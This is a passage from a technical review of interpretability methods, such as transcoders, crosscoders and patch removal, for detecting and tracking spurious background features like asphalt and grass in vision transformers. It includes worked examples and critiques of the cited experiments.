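Finding a direction with a probe uses the same labels as Ahsan and colleagues' method and needs no dictionary. Joseph and colleagues compared their latents with neurons and random latents, but not with a probe direction, so their results don't show that the dictionary was necessary. A dictionary could still be useful, because a probe finds only the confounder that someone thought to label, and a list of latents may reveal others.

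Waterbirds is of limited use for such comparisons because some image models show little background bias on it. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports dropping a plan to score dictionaries by how well they removed this bias, because DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer hardly showed it. In Darbinyan and colleagues' experiment, a probe on DINOv2 already scored 88.5% on the worst group, and probes trained on balanced scenes reached only 94.6%.

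## Concept circuits in vision transformers: finding background features without labels

Nearly every method described so far requires someone to name the confounder first. Joseph's and Ahsan's groups needed photographs already sorted by whether they showed water to identify the latents for water. Chen and colleagues tried to find unnamed confounders by checking which features a network's weights connect to a class. They call the resulting graph of features and connections a concept circuit.

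### Reading connections from the weights

In each layer of a vision transformer, attention moves information between patches, and then a small network called an MLP processes each patch separately. The layer adds the outputs of both steps to a running total, which later layers take as input.

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network. To find out how an asphalt latent in one layer affects a truck latent in a later one, researchers have to run many photographs through the network and measure the effect. A cross-layer transcoder makes it possible to estimate the effect from weights alone. Its latents read the input to one layer's MLP and help predict the output of that MLP and of every later one:

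$$z^{l} = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\,x^{l}), \qquad \hat y^{l} = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{l' \to l}\, z^{l'}$$

Here $x^l$ is the input to the MLP in layer $l$, $\phi$ sets weak values to zero, $z^l$ holds the strengths of the latents, and $\hat y^l$ is the predicted output. Training minimises the prediction error over all layers plus a penalty on active latents. *Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 paper by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, used such transcoders to trace computations in a language model. Chen and colleagues trained them on ImageNet photographs for three networks: CLIP, DINO (the predecessor of DINOv2) and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels. They chose 6,144 latents per layer, with about 35 active at a time. Transcoders with more latents, or with more active at a time, predicted the outputs better, but their latents were harder to interpret.

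The link strength between a latent $s$ and a latent $t$ in a later layer is

$$w_{s \to t} = \Big\langle \sum_{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{s,l},\; W_{\text{enc}}^{t} \Big\rangle,$$

where the sum runs over the layers between them. Suppose an asphalt latent in layer 3 adds (0.5, 0) to the output of layer 3, (0.3, 0.2) to that of layer 4 and (0.2, 0.1) to that of layer 5. By layer 6 it has added (1.0, 0.3) to the running total. If a truck latent in layer 6 has the encoder weights (2, 1), the link strength is 2 × 1.0 + 1 × 0.3 = 2.3.

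A strong link may mean nothing in practice. Superposition makes the vectors of unrelated features overlap, so a coral latent could have a link of 4 to the truck latent although coral and trucks hardly ever appear together. Chen and colleagues therefore multiply each link by how often both latents are active:

$$\hat w_{s \to t} = \Pr(a_s > 0 \text{ and } a_t > 0)\; w_{s \to t}$$

If asphalt and truck are active together 20% of the time, their weighted link is 0.46. If coral and truck are active together 0.1% of the time, their link is 0.004.

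The formula leaves out attention, which matters for backgrounds. The asphalt and the truck mostly appear in different patches, so the road can influence the truck's label only if attention carries information from one to the other. The link strength covers only computation within a patch, but it can still pick up asphalt once attention has copied information about it to the truck's patches or to the global entry that feeds the head, since Chen and colleagues also trained the transcoder on that entry. They list this indirect treatment of attention as a limitation of their method.

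### Testing the links

To test whether the links matter, Chen and colleagues identified the ten earlier concepts with the strongest weighted links in the circuits of each of 50 random ImageNet classes. They set each concept to its average strength, which removes its information about the particular image, and measured accuracy again. They repeated this with ten random concepts, with the ten strongest unweighted links, and with concepts chosen only by how often they were active together.

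| Accuracy | Unchanged | Random | Unweighted links | Co-activation only | Weighted links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| DINO | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Supervised transformer | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

The weighted links found the most important concepts in all three networks, and neither factor alone did nearly as well. The effect is much larger in CLIP than in DINO.

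Chen and colleagues describe the effect of removing random concepts as minimal, but doing so raised CLIP's accuracy by six points. The choice of photographs would explain a difference of only about one point, because fifty classes have about 2,500 validation images. Something in the procedure may raise CLIP's accuracy whichever concepts are removed, in which case the true effect of removing the ten strongest is closer to 44 points than to 38. The random baseline is also a weak comparison if it draws on the whole dictionary, because most latents are off in any given patch and removing them changes little.

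This test shows that the linked concepts matter, but it can't separate wheels from asphalt, since removing either would lower accuracy on trucks.

The links also describe the transcoder, which only approximates the network. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) replaced the outputs of CLIP's MLPs with their own transcoder's predictions. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes fell from 80.42% to 68.90% when they replaced every MLP for every patch, but it was 80.44% when they replaced only the last five MLPs and 80.86% when they replaced all of them for the global entry alone. So the approximation is worst for patches in the early layers, which is a problem for studying surfaces because Joseph and colleagues got their best results on Waterbirds by switching off scene latents in fairly early layers. Chatzoudis and colleagues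 also used twice as many latents per layer as Chen's group and allowed 128 to be active, so the sparser transcoder of Chen's group may well fit less closely.

A transcoder can fit a network closely and still give the wrong circuit. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a small artificial model with a known mechanism, that a transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of single steps, and that the usual sparsity penalties can encourage this. A network that goes from asphalt to "road scene" to "truck" might therefore appear to go straight from asphalt to truck. The evidence from real language models is preliminary. The error may do little harm when spotting a confounder, because asphalt would still be linked to truck, but it would mislead anyone deciding where in the network to intervene.

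### When a concept counts as spurious

For each class, Chen and colleagues first find the target concept, the one with the most influence on the class's score. They then collect photographs of the class from ImageNet and from two other labelled collections, LVIS and Visual Genome, and count how often each earlier concept is active in the same photograph as the target. Comparing this count with the link strength gives three categories:

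| | Often active with the target | Rarely active with the target |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong link** | causal | spurious |
| **Weak link** | non-discriminative | (no name) |

To recognize a class, a network shouldn't need a concept that most examples of the class lack. A concept that is common in photographs of the class but only weakly linked to it, such as sky behind birds, probably occurs with many classes and so doesn't help to tell them apart.

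Chen and colleagues show results for two classes in the supervised transformer. The rule picks out graffiti for "freight car" and a bird feeder for "hummingbird". Both results agree with *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022), in which Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues collected photographs that contain the misleading feature but not the object. They found that a feeder could make a classifier predict "hummingbird" rather than "bee" when there was no hummingbird in the picture.

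The evidence for automatic discovery is thin because it covers only two of a thousand classes, both with spurious features that were already known. There is no count of how many concepts the rule flags wrongly, and no test of how the freight-car score changes when the graffiti latent is turned off. Neither feature is a background surface, since graffiti is painted on the freight car itself and a feeder is a separate object. The 2022 work has closer examples, such as trees for "koala" and houses and a river for "gondola".

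A network can learn to rely on something that rarely occurs with the class, because a rare cue can be very informative when it does appear. If feeders are in 10% of hummingbird photographs and 0.01% of all others, seeing one multiplies the odds of "hummingbird" by a thousand. The rule is suited to this kind of cue, but it will also flag some core features. For example, a crocodile's open jaws are part of the crocodile but may be visible in only a few photographs.

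The rule has a further problem if it uses the weighted links, as the definition of the circuit implies. Weighting by co-activation weakens the links of the very concepts the rule is looking for. A concept active with the target 2% of the time would need an unweighted link 40 times as strong as that of a concept active with it 80% of the time to reach the same weighted strength. The two co-activation figures come from different sets of images, so the penalty may be less severe than this, but it still makes the rule likely to miss weaker confounders.

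### The gain of 11 points on Waterbirds

The paper's headline figure comes from a different procedure, which does use background labels. Chen and colleagues sorted the Waterbirds training photographs into those with water and those with land, then extracted an instance circuit for each set, containing only the concepts that matter for those images. To build a circuit, they multiply each latent's strength by the gradient of a later latent with respect to it, add up the results over all patches, and discard weak concepts and connections. In a separate test on CLIP, instance circuits preserved the network's behaviour 24.4% better on average than circuits built from sparse autoencoders.

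Chen's group assumed that concepts in both circuits describe the bird and that concepts in only one describe the scene. They set the scene concepts to their average strengths and left the trained head unchanged. This raised accuracy on waterbirds on land from 48% to 71%. The claimed gain of 11.0% is the difference from SpLiCE's 60%, so it is 11 percentage points, or about 71 of the 642 test photographs in that group. The starting accuracy and the SpLiCE result match those in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), by Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, to both decimal places. Chen's group probably took them from there, which would make the comparison less direct.

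The assumption about shared concepts has the same weakness as Joseph and colleagues' selection rule. Unless the researchers balanced the two sets first, webbed feet could easily end up only in the water circuit and be removed along with the lake.

The results also cover only birds on land. Accuracy on landbirds there fell from 98% to 95%, so part of the gain on waterbirds could come from a general shift towards answering "waterbird". Removing random active concepts produced the opposite shift, with 100% accuracy on landbirds and 22% on waterbirds. Landbirds on water would test this, because removing the background should raise their accuracy, whereas a shift towards "waterbird" would lower it. Chen and colleagues don't report results for that group.

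### Removing patches, and a detector's hands

Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, look for unnamed confounders without a dictionary. They remove one of an image's 196 patches, run the network on the other 195, and record how far the probability of the correct class drops. After doing this for every patch, they divide the largest drop outside the object's bounding box by the largest drop inside it:

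$$\text{M-TSI} = \frac{\max_{k\ \text{outside}} \Delta_k}{\max_{k\ \text{inside}} \Delta_k}$$

If removing a wheel lowers the probability of "truck" by 0.10 and removing the most important patch of road lowers it by 0.05, the score is 0.5. A score above 1 means that the most important patch lies outside the box. Deleting a patch isolates its effect better than painting over it, because the paint can affect the prediction. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a partly masked corgi as a doormat.

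On ImageNet photographs that all three networks classified correctly, the average score was 0.64 for a supervised transformer, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE, a network trained to fill in missing parts of images. The three have the same architecture, so the training method affects how much they use the surroundings. However, the highest scores are mostly for classes with tiny objects, such as "space bar", "puck" and "ping-pong ball". Kang and colleagues traced other high scores to inconsistent boxes. For example, one box for "rapeseed" covers a few plants, while another covers the whole field.

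They had no true list of confounders to check against, so they compared their scores on 4,375 images with a second measure, which adds noise to the object or its surroundings. The two measures agreed on whether an image scored above or below 1 in 59.5% to 79.5% of cases, depending on the network and the version of the score.

The method has a more basic weakness with asphalt and grass. If a lawn covers a hundred patches, removing one leaves 99, so a network could depend entirely on the lawn and still be almost unaffected by each removal. The score would then be low. The method is much better suited to compact cues, such as the watermarks it found in several ImageNet photographs.

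A sparse autoencoder can also reveal a confounder that nobody was looking for. Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025), in *BlueGlass*, trained one on Grounding DINO, a detector that draws boxes around objects described in text. They looked at the 64 detected regions in COCO photographs that activated each latent most strongly. One latent responded to hands and was often active when the detector predicted a knife or a mobile phone, including when the object was missing or hard to see. This suggests that the detector infers the object from the hand, but the researchers didn't switch the latent off to see whether the predictions changed. Most pictures of knives may include a hand, in which case the latent would be active whether or not the detector used it.

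### What "without labels" still assumes

Each of these methods requires other information in place of the confounder's name. The method from Kang's group requires a box around every object, and Nandigramwar's requires a person to look through pictures. Chen and colleagues' discovery rule requires class labels, a person to interpret the flagged latents, and reference photographs in which the confounder is not tied to the class.

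The reference photographs are the hardest to get. The rule treats the combined collections as an approximation to an unbiased world, but the supervised transformer was trained on one of them, ImageNet. LVIS consists of COCO photographs with new labels, and Visual Genome also draws on COCO, so those two overlap. If trucks appear on roads in all three, the asphalt concept will be strongly linked to "truck" and often active with it, and the rule will classify it as causal.

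In the first section's example, 95 of the 100 trucks stand on asphalt and 80 have visible wheels, so by these counts asphalt looks more like a part of a truck than wheels do. Rebalancing the set so that only half the trucks stand on asphalt lowers its count to 50, which is below the wheels but still not rare. Rebalancing by surface also requires someone to have thought of the surface already. A person reading through the concepts most strongly linked to "truck" would probably question asphalt, whichever category the rule had put it in, because they know that a road isn't part of a truck.

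## Asphalt and grass in a transformer trained on five tasks

The methods so far look for background features in a finished network. Masip and colleagues instead compared one network's features after each of five tasks to see how they change as training continues. Their paper is about forgetting in general, and most of its theory comes from a small artificial model. The transformer is its only case study on photographs, and asphalt and grass turned up there without anyone looking for them.

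### The network and its tasks

The researchers trained a small vision transformer, with six layers and 128 activations per patch, on Split CIFAR-10. In each task, the network had to tell two classes apart:

| Task | Classes |
|---|---|
| 1 | dog, truck |
| 2 | cat, automobile |
| 3 | horse, bird |
| 4 | frog, deer |
| 5 | aeroplane, ship |

For each new task, the network kept its weights from the previous task and trained for 100 passes through the new photographs. Each task had its own head, which makes the setting task-incremental. Training used no earlier photographs and no method to prevent forgetting. The researchers ran the whole sequence with four random seeds.

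CIFAR-10 photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers enlarged them to 224 by 224 and cut them into 196 patches, so each patch covers about 2.3 by 2.3 original pixels. A patch that small has a colour but almost no texture, so the network has little basis for telling asphalt from a grey wall until attention brings in information from the surrounding patches.

### One dictionary for five networks

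The sequence produces five versions of the network, one after each task. Training an ordinary sparse autoencoder on each version would give five dictionaries, whose latents would then have to be matched. This matching is unreliable because even two dictionaries trained on the same activations can differ in most of their latents. The network might still encode asphalt even if the asphalt latent had no match in the fifth dictionary.

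A crosscoder avoids the matching by using one set of latents for several sets of activations. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced it in 2024 in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series by Anthropic's interpretability researchers, for features that several layers of a network represent jointly. Masip and colleagues applied it to a single layer at five points in time. The encoder adds up contributions from all five versions:

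$$f(x) = \text{TopK}\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{5} W_{\text{enc}}^{t}\,a^{t}(x) + b_{\text{enc}}\Big)$$

Here $a^t(x)$ holds the activations of the network after task $t$. Each version then has its own decoder:

$$\hat a^{t}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}^{t}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}^{t}$$

A latent therefore has one strength per patch, $f_i(x)$, and five decoder vectors, $\phi_i^1$ to $\phi_i^5$. The researchers treat these as estimates of one feature's vector after each task. Training minimises

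$$\sum_{t}\|a^{t}(x)-\hat a^{t}(x)\| \;+\; \lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\sum_{t}\|\phi_i^{t}\|.$$

The second term penalises long decoder vectors, which pushes a latent's vector towards zero in any version that doesn't need it.

Suppose two versions of the network both encode asphalt along a single neuron, with a vector of length 0.6 after the first task and 0.2 after the last. A patch with asphalt at strength 2 gives activations of 1.2 and 0.4. If the encoder multiplies the first by 1.5 and the second by 0.5, the latent's strength is 1.8 + 0.2 = 2. The decoders multiply this strength by 0.6 and 0.2 to recover both activations. Because both versions share the same latent strength, the fading of asphalt shows up only in the two decoder vectors.

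The absolute length of such a vector means little, because doubling every strength of a latent and halving its five vectors leaves the reconstruction and the penalty unchanged. It is sensible to compare the lengths of one latent's five vectors with each other, but not the asphalt vector's length with the wheels vector's.

The researchers trained the crosscoders once, after the fifth task, on the training photographs from all five tasks. They trained a separate one for each seed and each of three layers: the first, the fourth (third from the end) and the last. Each crosscoder had 192 latents, one and a half times the 128 activations per patch in each version of the model, and kept six active at a time. Six latent strengths therefore describe 640 activations per patch across the five versions. This description is much coarser than the one Joseph and colleagues' autoencoders gave of CLIP, and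 a single latent may have to cover several related surfaces.

### A score for importance

To choose which latents to examine, Masip and colleagues multiplied two quantities. The contribution $\beta$ measures how well a latent predicts the label of a task, and the alignment $\gamma$ measures how strongly the task's head relies on it:

$$\beta_i = \text{average of } y(x)\,f_i(x), \qquad \gamma_i = w\cdot\phi_i, \qquad I_i = \beta_i\,\gamma_i$$

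Let the label $y$ be $+1$ for a truck and $-1$ for a dog, and let $w$ be the head's weights for a single score that is positive for trucks. Take the 200 photographs from the first section, in which 95 trucks and 5 dogs stand on asphalt, the grass counts are the reverse, and wheels are visible in 80 trucks. Suppose also that the sky is visible in 60 trucks' photographs and 60 dogs'. Each latent has strength 1 when its feature is present, and the $\gamma$ values are invented:

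| Latent | β | γ | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asphalt | (95 − 5)/200 = 0.45 | 0.6 | 0.27 |
| Wheels | 80/200 = 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Grass | (5 − 95)/200 = −0.45 | −0.2 | 0.09 |
| Sky | (60 − 60)/200 = 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

The head uses the sky, but the sky has zero importance because it is equally common in both classes. Grass appears more often with dogs, and the head counts it towards "dog", so both factors are negative and their product, the importance, is positive.

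The importances add up to 0.56, the average of the label times the score over the 200 photographs. These two quantities are equal in general because the score is the sum of $\gamma_i f_i(x)$ over all latents (a constant in the head cancels when the classes are balanced). A latent's importance is how much it contributes to the average margin by which the head classifies photographs correctly. The importance doesn't depend on the latent's arbitrary scale, because doubling the strengths doubles $\beta$ and halves $\gamma$.

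A latent can account for a large share of the average margin even if accuracy would not fall without it. If asphalt and wheels appear in the same truck photographs, both add to the margin there, although either might be enough to classify the truck. Photographs of trucks on grass and dogs on asphalt would show whether accuracy depends on the latent, but they make up only 5% of this set and barely affect the average.

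The score $\gamma$ is harder to interpret for the two earlier layers, where it is at best an approximation. It is the dot product of a layer's feature vector with the weights applied directly to that layer's activations, and the head is applied directly only to the last layer.

### Asphalt, grass and a flat surface

For each of the three layers, Masip and colleagues took the five most important latents for the dog-and-truck task. They chose the photographs from each of the five tasks that activated each latent most strongly, and overlaid maps of where it was active.

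The most important latent in the last layer (number 178) seemed to respond to asphalt, and the most important one in the third-to-last layer (number 167) seemed to respond to grass. Latents in the first layer were harder to interpret. The researchers write that many of the features "appear to correspond to confounders", but they name only asphalt and grass and don't count the others. They also write that the activations of the confounders "remain consistent across tasks", so the asphalt latent was active on patches in photographs of horses and ships as well as trucks.

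This is a plausible result for a network that learned to tell dogs from trucks. The crosscoder wasn't trained to find backgrounds, but a background ranked first in two of the three layers. The result comes from a single seed, since the latents are numbered and each seed's crosscoder had its own numbering. The researchers don't report whether asphalt or grass also ranked first in the other three seeds.

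The researchers also compare a latent in the third-to-last layer with one in the last layer. They say both seem to respond to a flat surface such as a floor or the ground, and they present the pair as a feature that stays the same across layers. But the latent from the third-to-last layer is number 167, which they elsewhere call grass. Unless the two figures come from different seeds, they have given the same latent two names. Both names may fit the pictures because grass is a flat surface, but only a latent for flat surfaces should also be active on a car park. With only 192 latents to cover ten classes, the crosscoder may well have had no separate latent for grass.

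The paper also describes this pair inconsistently. According to the text, a last-layer feature that mattered in task 1 faded and then re-emerged in the middle layer as important for task 5. According to the caption, the middle-layer latent (167) was learned in task 1 and the last-layer latent (131) in task 5. The importance rankings support the caption, since 167 is the middle layer's most important latent for task 1 and 131 isn't among the last layer's top five for that task.

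If the caption is right, the last layer has a latent for asphalt that mattered when the network learned trucks and another for flat ground that mattered when it learned aeroplanes and ships. Ground helps distinguish aeroplanes from ships because many aeroplanes are on runways, while ships are usually on water. Both latents might be active on the same grey surfaces. If so, the first latent's vector could shrink while the network still encoded the surface through the second, and tracking only one latent would underestimate how well the network retained the surface.

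### Still in the photographs

The columns of the figure show different photographs, one group from each task, with the same latent overlaid on them. The strength $f_i(x)$ is computed from all five versions of the network together, so there is no separate map for the network after each task. The steady activation maps therefore do not prove that the network retained an asphalt feature.

If the later network in the example with two versions had stopped encoding asphalt, the encoder could still arrive at a strength of 2 by multiplying the first activation by 1.67 and ignoring the second. The map of a runway image from task 5 would look the same, because the version from task 1, which had never trained on aeroplanes, still responds to asphalt.

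The maps therefore support the first meaning of persistence, that the surface is still present in the new images. Even for this, they are weaker evidence than they look, because each column shows the photographs that activated the latent most, and some photographs will always rank highest even if the latent barely activates in that task. Plots of how much the strengths vary are better evidence. According to Masip and colleagues, these show that the important features of every task stay active throughout the sequence.

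The contribution $\beta$ changes a great deal. The hand-labelled background colours that Chiu, Chen and Ma published for CIFAR-10 illustrate this for grass. A green background appears in 392 of the 2,000 test photographs for the first task, dogs and trucks, and in 946 of the 2,000 for the third, horses and birds. A latent with strength 1 on green would therefore be active more than twice as often in the third task as in the first. Yet its contribution would shrink in size from 0.075 to 0.02, because dogs are more likely than trucks to be on green, while horses and birds are about equally likely to be.

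In the researchers' theory, an old feature is most at risk when it keeps appearing in new tasks but its relation to the label changes, which follows from the update equations in the next section. They therefore describe the asphalt and grass latents as matching their worst case. The match is only partial, because the worst case also requires the feature's contribution to reverse sign, and the researchers don't report separate contributions for asphalt or grass.

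### Fading in the last layer

Whether the network still encodes a surface depends on the decoder vectors. Masip and colleagues measured the lengths of these vectors in the last layer, averaged over the five most important latents for each task. The vectors grew while the network was learning the task and shrank as it learned later ones, with the notable exception that they grew after the second task. The researchers attribute this to the similarity of the first two tasks, each of which pairs a pet with a road vehicle. The contributions of the features were closely aligned between these two tasks.

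The alignment $\gamma$ also fell, and so did accuracy on the old tasks. The measure of overlap between feature vectors hardly changed. That measure derives from a quantity called allocated capacity, which describes how cleanly a layer encodes a feature:

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2}$$

A feature whose vector is perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1, whatever the vector's length above zero. When vectors overlap, capacity also depends on their lengths. In the example from the first section, where a layer with two neurons encodes wheels, asphalt and beak as three evenly spaced vectors of length 1, each has a capacity of 2/3. If the asphalt vector shrinks to half its length, its capacity drops to 1/3, while those of wheels and beak rise to 0.76. To track overlap separately from shrinking, the researchers used a normalised version of the capacity,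 which is the measure that stayed largely stable in the last layer.

These are averages, and none is specific to asphalt. If five vectors start at length 0.6 and four shrink to 0.35, the average falls to 0.4 even though the fifth hasn't changed. Averaging also mixes latents whose scales aren't comparable, so one with long vectors can dominate. The asphalt vector belonged to the most important latent for task 1, so it probably faded along with the rest. The paper doesn't establish this, though its crosscoder contains the five lengths needed to do so.

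### Rebuilding the head

The old head for dogs and trucks doesn't change after the first task, so a drop in $\gamma$ means that the feature vector has shrunk or turned away from the head's weights. Halving the vector's length halves $w\cdot\phi_i$, and so does turning it 60 degrees away from the weights without changing its length. If the vector has only turned, new weights pointing in the right direction would restore the old accuracy.

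To separate the two, the researchers built a new head for each old task out of the current decoder vectors, each multiplied by the importance the latent had when the network learned the task:

$$w' = \sum_i I_i\,\phi_i^{\text{now}}$$

If a vector has turned, the rebuilt head turns with it. They compared this head with the original one and with a random combination of decoder vectors. The rebuilt head recovered accuracy on the first task but helped only marginally on the others. They conclude that the main problem is fading rather than misalignment. They suggest that the first task is an exception because it shares features with the second.

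That conclusion may be right, but the test can't show that the information was lost. The rebuilt head relies on latent $k$ with a strength of

$$w'\cdot\phi_k^{\text{now}} = I_k\,\|\phi_k^{\text{now}}\|^2 + \text{terms from overlapping vectors}.$$

A vector's length affects the rebuilt head's reliance on it twice, once through the head and once through the activations. If the vector shrinks to half its length without turning, the old head's reliance on it falls by half, while the rebuilt head's falls to a quarter. Rebuilding the head therefore corrects for turning but makes the effect of fading worse. A head trained afresh on old photographs could instead give the faded features larger weights, much as last-layer retraining did for the core features on Waterbirds.

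Fading alone doesn't destroy information unless other features drown out the faded one. Tasks 2 to 5 may have lost accuracy because their features became too weak beside the newer ones for any head to separate them, or because the rebuilt head was poor. Training a new head on each old task would help to distinguish these explanations and show how much of the asphalt signal was left. Masip and colleagues cite an analysis by Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann, which suggests that training on a few stored old examples is enough to limit forgetting in the representation, while the head needs more of them. This gives some support to the second explanation, but the analysis concerns networks that rehearse old examples, which this transformer did not.

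Some of the accuracy recovered on the first task, dogs against trucks, may have come from asphalt in the background. The rebuilt head gives the most weight to the most important latents, and the most important one for this task in the last layer seemed to respond to asphalt. The second task, cats against automobiles, would have kept asphalt useful and helped to preserve its vector, which fits the researchers' explanation that the two tasks share features. Testing the repaired model with images of dogs on asphalt and trucks on grass could show whether the repair restored its use of wheels, asphalt or both.

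### Earlier layers and a shared head

In the earlier layers, feature vectors grew longer over the sequence of tasks and features gained capacity, while features in the last layer lost capacity. The researchers call this surprising because previous work had described earlier layers as stable. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, by Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu, had reported that deeper layers are disproportionately responsible for forgetting, and that sequential training erases the directions in which those layers encode earlier tasks. Both studies found the loss in the later layers, and they differ only on whether the earlier layers stay stable or gain capacity.

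Growth in the middle of the network matters for grass, because the grass latent ranked first in the third-to-last layer. The capacities are again averages, but they suggest that a network can strengthen its encoding of a surface in one layer while the layer that feeds the head loses it. A surface can then persist in one of the second and third senses but not the other. A surface that hardly affects the old head's answers may still be available to any later task that needs it, as the flat-surface latent in the last layer perhaps was in task 5.

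Masip and colleagues suggest that future methods could reduce forgetting by using features in earlier layers to restore their faded counterparts in the last layer. If applied to every important feature, such a method would also restore the asphalt feature. The researchers think their framework can help decide which knowledge to keep and which to forget, but this would require a reliable way to distinguish confounders from core features. In this case, the only way to do so was to look at the images.

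A later version of the paper, which Masip and colleagues first posted in January 2026, repeats the experiment in the class-incremental setting, with one head for all ten classes. The vector lengths and alignments fell less sharply than with separate heads, but the overlap measure was more sensitive to new tasks. Features seem to fade less in this setting and overlap more. The researchers had expected more pressure on old features, because a shared head training on cats and automobiles also learns to give "dog" and "truck" low scores for every photograph in that task. They don't explain the difference, except to note that the standard classification loss makes the dynamics complicated.

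A shared head should also make asphalt less useful, because the head has to tell trucks from automobiles. But the repeat experiment reports the same averages as the main experiment, with no separate results for asphalt or grass.

### Tests still to be done

The names "asphalt" and "grass" are guesses from pictures, like the names of the latents in CLIP and DINOv2, and the researchers did not test them by ablation. Ablating a crosscoder latent would subtract its contribution from one version of the network, using that version's decoder vector. Ablating the asphalt latent in the network right after training on the dog-and-truck task, and measuring accuracy on both classes, would show whether the network relied on it. Repeating this after each later task would show whether the reliance lasted. The test would also need control ablations of random latents with similar strengths.

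Photographs with swapped backgrounds would test the network without the dictionary. The colour labels for CIFAR-10 already allow a rough version of this test, which could compare accuracy on the 121 test trucks with green backgrounds and the 180 with grey ones after every task. If the network depended on surfaces, accuracy should be lower on the trucks with green backgrounds after the first task, and the difference should change as the asphalt and grass vectors do. A few hundred photographs can reveal only a large difference, but that would be more direct evidence than activation maps that the network uses the surfaces.

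The researchers call the results preliminary because of the limited scale, and warn that sparse autoencoders can be difficult to tune and give only approximate features. Their network is tiny by current standards and was trained on enlarged thumbnails in two-class tasks, where a background can help more in telling classes apart than it could with a thousand classes. A large network pretrained on varied photographs would already encode wheels and roads before the first task, and later tasks might disturb those features much less.

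No one is known to have repeated the asphalt and grass analysis, though researchers have had less than a year to do so. Two papers from later in 2026 combine the same ideas. *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) studies how networks retain their representations in continual learning. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), which cites Masip and colleagues, uses sparse autoencoders to reduce forgetting rather than to observe it.

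## Why a background feature survives or fades when the task changes

In the transformer trained on five tasks, the average length of the important feature vectors grew while the network learned a task and mostly shrank during later tasks. Masip and colleagues explain such changes with a model small enough to work through by hand. Given the photographs for a new task, the model predicts whether the vector for a surface such as asphalt will grow, shrink or stay the same length.

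### The feature-reader model

The model skips the work of detecting features. Its input is already a list of feature strengths $f_i(x)$, none of them negative. The layer and its head, with weights $w$, then work as in the first section and give each photograph one score:

$$\hat y(x) = \sum_j \gamma_j f_j(x), \qquad \gamma_j = w\cdot\phi_j.$$

Training adjusts the head's weights and the feature vectors to reduce the squared error $\tfrac12(\hat y - y)^2$.

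1. Adding a small vector $d$ to $\phi_i$ changes the score of a photograph by $f_i(x)\,(w\cdot d)$. The gradient of the loss is therefore $(\hat y - y)\,f_i(x)\,w$, which always lies along the head's weights.
2. Now average this over the photographs of the new task. The average of $y\,f_i$ is the contribution $\beta_i$. The score is a sum over features, so the average of $\hat y\,f_i$ is $\sum_j \gamma_j\Sigma_{ij}$. The co-activation $\Sigma_{ij}$ is the average of $f_i f_j$, a single number that is large when two features are often strong in the same photograph.
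3. Gradient descent moves the vector against the gradient by a step size $\eta$.

The expected update is

$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\Big(\sum_j \gamma_j\,\Sigma_{ij} - \beta_i\Big)\,w.$$

The bracket compares how closely the scores follow feature $i$ with how closely the labels do. If the scores follow asphalt more closely than the labels do, the bracket is positive and the asphalt vector moves away from the head's weights. If the scores follow it less closely, the vector moves towards those weights. The head's weights change by the same rule with the roles swapped, so each feature moves them towards or away from its own vector.

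### One surface and three new tasks

In a simple example, a layer with two neurons encodes asphalt as $\phi = (1, 0)$. The head for a new task starts with $w = (0.2, 0.4)$, so $\gamma = 0.2$. Asphalt is present at strength 1 in half of the new photographs, so its mean squared strength is 0.5. The step size is 0.1, and for now asphalt is the only feature.

If 90% of the photographs with asphalt show the class labelled +1, the contribution is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.4. The bracket is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.3, so the vector changes by (0.006, 0.012) and grows. If asphalt is equally common in both classes, the contribution is 0, the bracket is 0.1 and the vector changes by (−0.002, −0.004). If 90% of the photographs with asphalt show the other class, the contribution is −0.4, the bracket is 0.5 and the vector changes by (−0.01, −0.02). The first step shortens the vector about five times as much when asphalt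 mostly appears with the other class as when it is equally common in both.

To find where training ends, one can let the head learn too and repeat the update in very small steps until nothing changes. The last column follows an old head with fixed weights (0.6, 0), which started with a reliance on asphalt of 0.6:

| Asphalt in the new task | First step | Final length of the vector | New head's final reliance | Old head's final reliance |
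|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the label (β = 0.4) | (0.006, 0.012) | 1.17 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| Uninformative (β = 0) | (−0.002, −0.004) | 0.98 | 0 | 0.59 |
| Predicts the opposite (β = −0.4) | (−0.01, −0.02) | 1.17 | −0.8 | 0.68 |

The largest first step doesn't lead to the shortest vector. In each small step, the squared length changes by roughly $-2\eta\gamma$ times the bracket, so the vector shrinks while training moves the new head's reliance toward zero and grows while training moves it away. In the conflicting case, the reliance falls from 0.2 to −0.8. The vector shrinks to 0.98 as the reliance reaches zero, then grows because asphalt has become useful evidence for the other class. In the uninformative case, training stops when the reliance reaches zero, where the vector is shortest.

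The conflicting case is harder to define when each task has its own head. Whether automobiles or cats are labelled +1 is arbitrary, and if a new head starts from random weights, reversing all of its task's labels makes no difference on average to the feature vectors. A real conflict therefore needs at least two features. For example, if asphalt and wheels favour the same class in one task and opposite classes in the next, the network may have to rearrange their vectors relative to each other.

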